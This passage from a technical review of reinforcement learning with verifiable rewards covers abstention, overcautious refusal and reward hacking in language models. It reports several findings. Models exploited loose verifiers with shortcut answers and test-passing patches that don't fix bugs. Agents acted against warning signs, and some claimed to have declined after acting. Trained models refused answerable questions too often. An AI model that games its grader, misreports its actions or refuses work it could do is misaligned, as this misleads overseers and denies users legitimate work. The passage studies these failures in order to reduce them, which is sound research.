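*Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 answers to each problem and compared only answers to the same problem, because hard problems lead to both longer answers and more failures. Even then, longer answers were less accurate, both for an ordinary Qwen model and for one with extensive RLVR training. This may be partly because answers that run out of tokens count as both long and wrong.

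Wrong answers usually go wrong early. The researchers cut them off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from there. For most of them, the model was much less likely to succeed when continuing from the first 20% than when starting from scratch. Its chances fell further as more of the wrong answer was kept.

During training with DAPO, answers grew steadily longer as the model did more checking, correcting and switching between approaches. Wrong answers were noticeably longer than correct ones, because the model kept extending and patching attempts that had started badly when it should have abandoned them.

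### Rewarding a fresh start

Re² trains a model to recognize when to start again. For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and the training procedure cuts each one at a random point in its first 80%. The model then continues each shortened answer eight times. A continuation can end with a correct answer (reward 1), a wrong answer (reward 0) or a statement that it would be better to redo the question.

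The reward for restarting is the estimated chance that a new attempt would succeed. Let c be the share of continuations from the other seven beginnings that end correctly, and s the share that end in a restart. If the model may restart up to five times,

reward for restarting = c × (1 − s⁵) / (1 − s)

For example, if 40% of attempts end correctly and 20% end in a restart, the reward is 0.50. Restarting then raises the expected reward if the current attempt has less than a 50% chance of success, while finishing is better if the chance is higher.

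Training raised the share of attempts that ended in a restart from 0.5% to over 30%. Answers also stopped getting longer, and correct, wrong and abandoned attempts ended up about the same length. Early in training, the model tended to restart for superficial reasons, such as getting close to the token limit. Later, its restarts depended more on whether the approach was sound.

With the same number of generated training tokens, Re² beat DAPO on average for all five models tested, by 2.7 to 5.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 21.2% on AIME 2025 with Re² and 8.6% with DAPO. But a model that restarts gets another attempt, and the scores don't adjust for the extra tokens this uses. When Wang, Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of samples and took a majority vote, Re² was reliably ahead only with more than 64 samples. With few samples, it could do worse, because many of them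 ended in a restart and gave no answer.

Re² didn't help with problems that the original model could never solve. The DAPO model usually gave wrong answers to these, while the Re² model almost always restarted, which is close to abstaining. It probably learned to do this on problems where restarting sometimes led to a correct answer, because when no attempt at a problem ever succeeds, restarting and answering wrongly both get zero reward.

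## Unanswerable questions and the habit of always answering

Re² trained a model to restart when an attempt was going badly, but the model still couldn't earn a reward by saying that it was stuck. Ordinary RLVR also gives no reward for abstention (declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know"), because it rewards only correct answers. This matters most for questions that have no correct answer because they leave out a necessary fact or contradict themselves.

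### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training only on problems that are supposed to have answers affects abstention. They used PPO to train four models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on the competition problems in DeepScaleR. In every prompt, they instructed the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer, and they counted only that exact phrase as a refusal.

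The researchers tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two were 600 math word problems from UMWP and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. The third, SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), contains 246 problems that the researchers made and checked themselves.

Refusals fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Nine of the other eleven refusal rates were 2% or lower after training. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax, because the models now invented answers to questions they should have declined. Even before training, though, no model refused more than about a fifth of the questions, averaged over the three sets.

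### Making a problem unanswerable

To build SUM, Shi and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite DeepScaleR problems. It could delete a key fact or make one vague, add an impossible condition, make the question about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. It could also leave a problem alone if no change would look natural.

In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The numbers run from 1 to 69, and the answer is 7. The rewritten version leaves out the starting number. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked out that they ran from 27 to 44, and answered 37. That answer fits the remaining information, but so does 7, so the problem has no single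 answer. A model trained with some unanswerable problems noted that neither the first number nor the count was known, and answered "I don't know".

Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples from o3-mini and from GPT-4o, and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites and 67% of GPT-4o's to be correct. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even with o3-mini, roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems may reward a refusal for the wrong reason.

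### Why answering wins

If abstaining always earns 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward. If seven rollouts in a group of eight say "I don't know" and one guesses correctly, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38. If no rollout guesses correctly, refusals and wrong answers all earn a reward of 0, and the update favours neither. Training therefore discourages refusal through problems that the model can sometimes answer, including those with guessable answer formats, and the habit of answering then carries over to questions that nobody can answer.

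Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, saw the same thing with factual questions. They trained two models with GRPO on NaturalQuestions and rewarded only correct answers. Both models stopped abstaining early in training, but the effect on wrong answers differed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had rarely abstained before, and it learned enough that its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on 32.5% of the questions. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, so more than half of the former abstentions became errors.

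RLVR may not be the only cause of this habit. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492 factual questions, compared with 76 for a version trained to imitate written reasoning and 63 for one trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation alone removed nearly all the abstentions. But the imitated reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the smaller model may have copied a habit that RLVR had created.

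### Mixing unanswerable problems back in

Shi and colleagues then replaced part of the training set with SUM problems, for which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. On answerable problems, refusals and wrong answers still earned 0. The table compares ordinary training with training on a mix containing 10% unanswerable problems. The first three rows give the percentage of unanswerable questions the model refused, and the others give its accuracy on answerable problems.

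| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, refused | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SelfAware, refused | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| SUM, refused | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
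| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the four models refused far more often than they had before training. Accuracy over the five answerable sets fell by two to four points on average. The largest losses were on AMC, which has only 40 problems, so ten points there means four problems. Accuracy scores count refusals as errors, so these figures don't show whether the models made more mistakes or refused problems they could have solved.

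Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable had little effect on the small mathematics model. At 30%, the model refused about 90% of the unanswerable test questions, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Shi and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, so they interpret the results on SelfAware as a sign that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty. The evidence for this is incomplete, because all the SelfAware questions in the test are unanswerable, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100%.

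### When refusing pays for a model that can't tell

A simple calculation shows how the mix can teach either honest abstention or giving up. Suppose that a share m of the training problems is unanswerable and that the model can't distinguish them from the rest. If it refuses, it earns 1 with probability m. If it answers, it earns 1 only when the problem is answerable and it gets it right, which has probability (1 − m) × p, where p is its chance of solving an answerable problem. Refusing therefore pays better when

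p < m / (1 − m)

| Share of unanswerable problems | Refusing pays if the chance of solving is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

With 10% unanswerable problems, a model that always refuses earns 10 points per 100 problems, and one that always answers earns 90p, where p is the fraction of answerable problems it solves. If the model can recognize difficulty but not missing information, and unanswerable problems are equally common at every difficulty, the same comparison applies at each level. The model would keep answering easy problems and refuse any that it solves less than 11% of the time, even though it might have learned something new from them.

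A model that can partly tell the two kinds apart has a different threshold for each problem. Let L be how many times more common the problem's visible features are among unanswerable problems than among answerable ones. The threshold becomes

p < L × m / (1 − m)

Suppose a missing number makes L equal to 20. With a 10% mix, the threshold is then above 1, so refusing earns more reward on average, however good the model is at mathematics. If nothing seems to be missing and L is 0.1, the threshold is only 1.1%, so trying is worthwhile even when the model is unlikely to succeed. The better the model is at spotting what is missing, the less the mix discourages it from trying hard problems.

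The results for higher shares of unanswerable questions suggest that the models could often tell which questions were unanswerable. When half the training set is unanswerable, a model that can't tell does best by refusing everything. After training on that mix, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy fell only from about 55% to 45%. Llama's accuracy fell proportionally more, from 36% to 25%. Some of this skill could come from recognizing o3-mini's editing style, but the high refusal rates on UMWP, which o3-mini didn't write, suggest that the models didn't rely on style alone.

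The threshold compares expected rewards and doesn't predict how quickly training reaches the behavior with the higher one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar comparison in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems and received a reward of r for a correct answer or b for saying "I don't know" on any problem. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering has the higher expected reward if 0.70 × r is greater than b. Across seven set-ups, which also covered logic and code, no run in which answering had the higher expected reward ended with the model giving up on answering.

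Just below the threshold, a run might or might not collapse, because practice raised the model's success rate while the certain reward discouraged it from trying. In a control on the logic task, the researchers rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that improving earned no extra reward. Every control run below the threshold collapsed. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they note that the division moves the threshold.

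### Abstain-R1

Liang, Zhai and Kang (*Abstain-R1*, 2026) used SUM's training problems in a later test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first trained the model to imitate 4,600 worked examples, some of which were refusals to answer with an explanation of what was missing. They then trained it with GRPO on about 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable problems.

Refusing an unanswerable problem earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a second language model judged that the answer correctly identified the missing information. Refusing an answerable problem incurred a penalty of 1 point. If a penalty of c is added to the earlier calculation, and a correct refusal earns the full reward of 1, a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart scores higher by refusing only when its pass rate p is below m/(1 − m) − c. With m at 30%, a penalty of 0.43 means refusing never scores higher, whatever the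 pass rate.

The researchers trained versions with three different penalties. The table shows their results on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other fields.

| Penalty for refusing an answerable problem | Refusing blindly pays below | Accuracy on answerable questions | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused |
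|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 | never | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| 1 | never | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

The results fit the calculation. The original model refused 18.8% of the answerable questions, and training without a penalty raised that to more than a third. With a penalty of 0.5, the rate was only about a fifth, and doubling the penalty changed little.

The final version refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 9.4% for that original model, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, refused 52.2%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and Liang and colleagues conclude that abstention didn't reduce ordinary performance.

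The final model compares less favourably with another of their runs, which had the same preparation but no unanswerable problems in the reinforcement learning stage. That run reached 67.5% accuracy and refused only 0.5% of answerable questions. The final model refused 19.9 percentage points more of these questions, and its accuracy was 10.3 points lower. If the two models were otherwise equally able, about half of the extra refusals were on questions the final model could have answered correctly.

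The run without unanswerable problems also reproduces the hallucination tax, starting from a much higher refusal rate. The model refused 51.9% of unanswerable questions after the imitation stage, but only 4.4% after RLVR on answerable problems alone. The penalty for refusing probably made this drop steeper than ordinary RLVR would have.

Refusal rates from different papers aren't comparable. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 71% of the SelfAware questions without extra training. That is far too high to be consistent with the refusal rates Shi and colleagues report before training. The prompts and the way refusals are counted apparently make a large difference.

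### Rewarding abstention when the model doesn't know

The experiments above label each problem as answerable or not. A developer may also want a model to abstain when a question is answerable but the model is unlikely to answer it correctly. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the model is right more than half the time.

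Gao and colleagues found that this scheme can make a model abstain far too often. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If there are four of each, GRPO gives every abstention an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same even if the reward for abstaining were only slightly higher than the reward for a wrong answer. These groups train the model to abstain before training has shown which questions it can learn to answer.

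Their own method rewards abstention only when no rollout in the group is correct. If at least one is, abstaining receives the same penalty as a wrong answer. In a first stage, part of the data uses the simple right-or-wrong reward, which gives abstention no advantage in groups without a correct answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, in percent.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
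|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| *KARL* | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

The fixed scheme left the model with fewer correct answers than it had before training. The effect was worse for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which abstained on 83.0% of questions and answered 11.9% correctly. *KARL* avoided that loss, but its rate of correct answers was still 13.6 percentage points lower than with the simple reward.

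*KARL*'s method would also reward the model for giving up on a problem it can sometimes solve when the group of sampled answers contains no correct one, which happens often if the group is small. This weakness matters more for mathematics than for factual recall.

Once a model has nearly stopped answering, it may not recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model with a learned switch between answering and abstaining. As the probability of answering approaches zero, the gradient that could raise it fades, and so does the KL penalty's pull towards the original model. In the paper's analysis, the model drifts slowly towards answering nothing and can escape only extremely slowly.

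Bottman and Oblomkov's logic experiment gives a reason to train a model to answer well before rewarding it for declining to answer. They first rewarded attempts generously and then cut the reward. In three runs, the model still made honest attempts on at least 67% of the relevant problems. When they used the lower reward from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15% during training and was at most 47% at the end.

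Models often hold information that would help them abstain, but they can keep writing anyway if nothing in their training rewards stopping. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activations whether the answer in progress would be correct. They then stopped any answer whose estimated chance of success fell below the value of abstaining. Without this method, the Phi-3 model solved 16% of OlympiadBench problems. When the method stopped 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were correct, compared with 34% for other ways of choosing which answers to stop.

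### Agents that should have stopped

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as booking travel or editing files. Its mistakes can be harder to undo than a wrong answer. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The second task in each pair is the same as the first except for one change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification instead of going ahead. For example, a request may lack a necessary detail, a tool may fail, or a file may be marked as the 2024 version while the official register lists 2025.

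On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained correctly in 59.1% of those they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero on that measure, and one that chose at random could score at most 25%.

The agents went ahead without objecting in 19.7% of runs on tasks that called for abstention. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user why they had stopped. In 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had seen it and continued anyway in 74% of the failures.

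The risk of lasting damage didn't make the agents noticeably more careful. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something in the environment and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

The study didn't train any models, so it can't establish that RLVR caused the gap. More capable models also weren't always worse at abstaining. Later Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Each model attempted each task once, and another language model judged the final responses.

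### Why agents might keep going

In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn proposes that a model could learn never to stop trying if it trains in enough environments without a simulated user. In real use, an agent that has run out of legitimate ideas for a programming task could tell the user. Many training environments may not simulate one, so admitting this never earns a reward there, and only continued attempts can.

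Adding some impossible tasks might not solve the problem. A developer could reward the agent for reporting that a file doesn't exist, but the agent finds that out within a few steps. If no training task takes a very long effort to recognize as impossible, the model may learn to admit defeat early or not at all. The threshold above applies to the share of unanswerable tasks among those that look alike to the model. If that share is zero for long tasks, giving up on a long task never increases the expected reward, however many short impossible tasks the training set contains.

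The last part of the argument is that different companies and contractors build the environments, and their simulated users may reward different behaviour when an agent asks for clarification, changes the plan or reports a failure. If there is no consistent rule to learn, the agent's safest default is to persist with the task. 1a3orn compares this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where disagreement between raters may have taught models to give vague answers that nobody strongly disliked.

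This is a hypothesis, and 1a3orn says there is no direct evidence that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between warning signs visible at the start and those that appear during the work, but their tasks are far shorter than the ones 1a3orn has in mind, so their results don't settle the question.

One reader of the post replied that an intelligent system should look for unusual methods when the normal ones fail, so the trouble is which methods it is willing to try. Another answered that this holds only if the problem is important enough, and that it is often better to ask whether the user wants to continue.

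Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes related misbehaviour mostly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. The two explanations call for different remedies. Better grading would stop a model from earning rewards for work that only looks finished, or for cheating on an impossible task. But if the grader gives zero to both a failed attempt and an honest report of failure, the model still has no reason to admit failure.

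## Problems whose grader is easier to satisfy than the task

If a grader accepts work that it should reject, a model may earn a reward without doing the task. This is usually called reward hacking. It differs from a lucky guess, which ends in the right answer. The difficulty of the problems matters as well as the flaw in the grader, because when a model can't solve a problem and earns nothing for admitting failure, the flaw is its only source of reward.

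### Rules and lists

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models problems about trains. Each problem describes the trains' cars, including features such as colour, and states which trains run east and which run west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

A correct rule can be worded in many ways, so the verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the problem and checks whether it gives the right directions. A list of the eastbound trains also passes, although it explains nothing and wouldn't apply to a new train.

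To tell rules from lists, the researchers check each answer again on a copy of the problem in which the trains and cars have new names but the same features. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the second.

The problems have 20 levels of complexity, grouped into four tiers of 250 problems each, and each model answered each problem once. In the table, accuracy includes only answers that pass the second check. The last column is calculated from the rounded accuracy figures and gives the share of shortcuts among the hard-tier answers that the original check would accept.

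| Model | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Accuracy, hard | Shortcuts among accepted answers, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% | 96% |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
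| OLMo 3.1, 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% | about 58% |

Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 were in the medium and hard tiers. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500, but the share in those tiers was even higher among the rest, at 128 of 132.

OLMo 3 used no shortcuts in 1,000 problems, while OLMo 3.1, which had the same kind of training but more RLVR, used 13. This difference is unlikely to be chance, because if OLMo 3 had used shortcuts at the same 1.3% rate, the probability of seeing none would be about two in a million. The result fits the idea that longer RLVR strengthens shortcuts, but it comes from only one pair of models, which also differed in accuracy on the basic problems (99% for OLMo 3 and 81% for OLMo 3.1).

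Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, and concluded that the behaviour is specific to RLVR-trained models. But three of the eight RLVR entries in their results also took no shortcuts, and they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

### Other comparisons of released models

Most of the five models tested in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) also cheated more often when games were harder. The models played Wordle and two other puzzles with access to a simulated file system that contained ways to win without solving the puzzle, and a program recorded whether they used these shortcuts. The researchers raised the difficulty through five levels, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. The individual cheating rates are rough, because each model played only ten games at each level of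 each puzzle.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited flawed tasks 32% to 170% more often than the first across the four pairs.

However, harder tasks didn't always lead to more cheating. Of the eight settings in that study, the three with the highest average exploit rates included a set of easy programming problems but not a set of hard ones. Each problem had one test that expected a wrong output, and a model counted as cheating only if its code passed that test and all the others. The others are easier to pass on an easy problem, so difficulty may encourage cheating only when it doesn't also make the exploit harder.

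### The same training with two verifiers

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes shortcuts, so Helff and colleagues ran a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the train problems for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded using the original check and the other using the check with new names.

In training with the loose verifier, scores on the loose and strict checks rose together until about step 250. The loose score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In training with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

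This is good evidence that a loose verifier can cause the habit and that a stricter one can prevent it, although the researchers report only one run with each verifier. They didn't vary the difficulty of the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show that hard problems cause shortcuts.

### What share of the rewards goes to exploits

A simple calculation shows why difficulty could matter. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts exploit the grader on every problem, easy or hard. The share of rewarded attempts that are exploits is then

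share = exploits / (exploits + honest passes)

| Attempts that solve the problem honestly | Attempts that exploit the grader | Exploits among rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0% | 1% | 100% |

The model cheats equally often in every row, but on the hardest problems training rewards only cheating. The results for OLMo 3.1 are much the same. It used two shortcuts on the 250 basic-tier problems and seven on the 250 hard-tier problems, which is a small difference. But shortcuts made up about 1% of the answers that the loose check would accept in the basic tier and more than half in the hard tier.

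Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when the share grows during training. Let p be the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, and q the share of accepted attempts that are exploits. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the log odds of an accepted attempt being an exploit change at the rate

p(1 − p) × (leakage + q × D)

D measures how much the update that favours exploits differs from the one that favours correct answers, and it is never negative. Leakage is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. When leakage is negative, this learning can reduce the share of exploits. The D term always favours growth in that share, and it becomes stronger as exploits take up more of the rewards.

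If D is the same for two problems, the push from this second term depends on p(1 − p) × q. In the example, this product is 0.0049 for the problem solved half the time and 0.0098 for the one solved 1% of the time. The share of exploits is about 25 times as high on the harder problem, but the push is only twice as strong because rewards are much rarer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises the ratio to about seven when groups are large. Hard problems are therefore riskier, but by less than the 25-fold difference in shares.

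A pass-rate filter can make this worse. Dynamic sampling normally drops a problem the model never solves, but exploits make the problem look solvable. The filter then keeps the groups that contain both exploits and failures, where only the exploits have a positive advantage. Once half of the attempts are exploits, the problem appears to be of ideal, medium difficulty, although the model has never solved it.

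Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect exploits from the attempts and rewards alone, because the verifier gives the same reward to correct answers and to wrong answers it accepts. Detecting exploits requires separate information about what is correct, such as the renamed problems or an audit of some accepted answers.

### Planting an exploit

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small training experiments that varied difficulty. The company's researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 steps to write short texts that met conditions such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted sum of the score on these conditions and a bonus for including the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. They varied the difficulty by changing which conditions counted and how the conditions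 were combined.

| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half the bonus was earned |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition required | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one condition sufficient | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

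The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model to improve at, and slowest when the model could gradually get better at it. Prime Intellect concludes that hacking is least likely on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model can also earn more reward by getting better at the task itself.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Middling difficulty delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, and the post reports no repeated runs. The two middling set-ups also differ by 19 steps, and the gap between the hardest set-up and the nearer of them is only slightly larger.

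The result for very easy tasks probably depends on the reward being a weighted sum, because a text that meets every condition still scores higher if it includes the hidden word. With an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, an attempt that already passes gains nothing by cheating. The result for very hard tasks is more likely to carry over to pass-or-fail rewards.

A separate experiment varied how common the exploit was at the start. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and in each run a different word earned the bonus. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half, while "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 48% when training ended. In this experiment, rarer exploits still spread, but more slowly.

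### Why some training sets resist

Other problems in the training set can suppress an exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer to each problem. Before RLVR, the wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When every problem accepted a different wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 accepted the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

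The difference arises because all the problems share the model's parameters. Whenever the grader for one problem rejects a wrong answer, the model becomes less likely to give that kind of answer on the other problems too. In a simplified analysis, an exploit tends to become more common when the weighted share of problems whose graders accept it is higher than the model's average pass rate. The weights are larger for problems on which the model often tries the exploit and for those that most affect the others.

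By this rule, an exploit that works on 30% of problems would tend to spread while the model passes 10% of its attempts and fade once it passes 60%. A training set of very hard problems would therefore be more vulnerable to exploits than a mixed one. Li and colleagues warn that their models don't meet the rule's assumptions. The learning rate also affected whether exploits grew. Still, the rule fits the train problems, where listing the trains works on every problem.

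A loose verifier doesn't always do visible harm. In a preregistered experiment, Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained a model with GRPO on short Python exercises, using either the original tests or a stricter set as the reward. Rajan (2026, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*) reports that the difference between the two on held-out problems was 0.20 percentage points. The model may already have been able to solve most of these basic exercises, which would have made exploits a small share of its rewards, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't vary difficulty. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to cheat on coding problems unless prompted to look for exploits.

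A model can also learn to cheat before RLVR begins. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues turned the Countdown number puzzle into a programming task in which the model could tamper with the problem or its tests. They collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those they kept were cheats.

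Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but when it was first trained to imitate o4-mini's attempts, it cheated on 96% of test problems by the end of RLVR. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after the same imitation training. Selecting the teacher's attempts by outcome has the same weakness as a pass-rate filter, because any selected attempt at a puzzle the teacher can't solve is a cheat.

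### How many coding tasks accept wrong solutions

Rajan measured how common loose graders are in coding tasks. The main audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For each task, a language model tried to write a code change that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing change alongside the reference fix to confirm that the two behaved differently.

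Claude Sonnet 4 found such a change for 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8% on average over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The attackers also saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. Some of the accepted changes may have been valid alternatives. Counting only those that behaved differently on a case described in the bug report lowers Sonnet 4's rate from 22.4% to 8.2% and Sonnet 5.5's from 57.8% to 21.8%.

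These figures show what the tests would accept, which is more than models usually submit. Rajan also examined 873 accepted solutions from the data used to train an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the task, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of all the solutions to be wrong. The corresponding figure in a second training set was 5.4%. No person checked the model's verdicts.

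Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 points more often than other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. Most of this gap reflects whether a task is passable at all, so it doesn't show that the models cheated. Sonnet 5.5 passed the tests by any means on only 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones, and the gap for those 32 was almost as large, at 27.1 points. After combining three attacker runs and comparing only passable tasks, Rajan still found that models passed the hackable ones somewhat more often (p = 0.014). Whatever the cause, a filter that removes tasks with low pass rates would tend to keep the hackable ones.

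Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of them rejected the reference fix. Such a test can make a task impossible to pass honestly, leaving any exploit that still works as the only way to earn reward. Something similar happened in Prime Intellect's experiments when the researchers banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The ban made the visible task harder, and the model exploited the hidden bonus more.

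### Would removing never-solved problems help?

If exploits earn all the reward on problems that the model never solves honestly, removing those problems should reduce cheating. None of these experiments tested this in a large training run. A direct test would take a training set with a known exploit, remove the problems that the model never solves honestly, and compare the result with a run in which the same number of problems were removed at random.

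The filter would have to count only passes where the model solves the problem without an exploit, because an ordinary pass rate counts exploits as successes and would keep the problems the filter should remove. It would also keep problems that the model solves without an exploit 1% of the time, where exploits could still account for half the reward. Some of the problems it removes might have become solvable later.

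A developer with a strict, inexpensive verifier could train with it, as Helff and colleagues did. Removing never-solved problems would be most useful when the developer can afford a strict check, such as careful human review, for a sample of attempts at each problem but not for every attempt during training.

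## Mixing mathematics, code and other domains

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one kind of task. The developer of a general assistant also wants it to write code, follow detailed instructions and use tools, and each domain has its own problems and verifier. A developer can pool all the problems in one run (joint training), train on one domain after another (staged training), or train a separate specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists.

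Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write the objective of joint training as a weighted sum over D domains:

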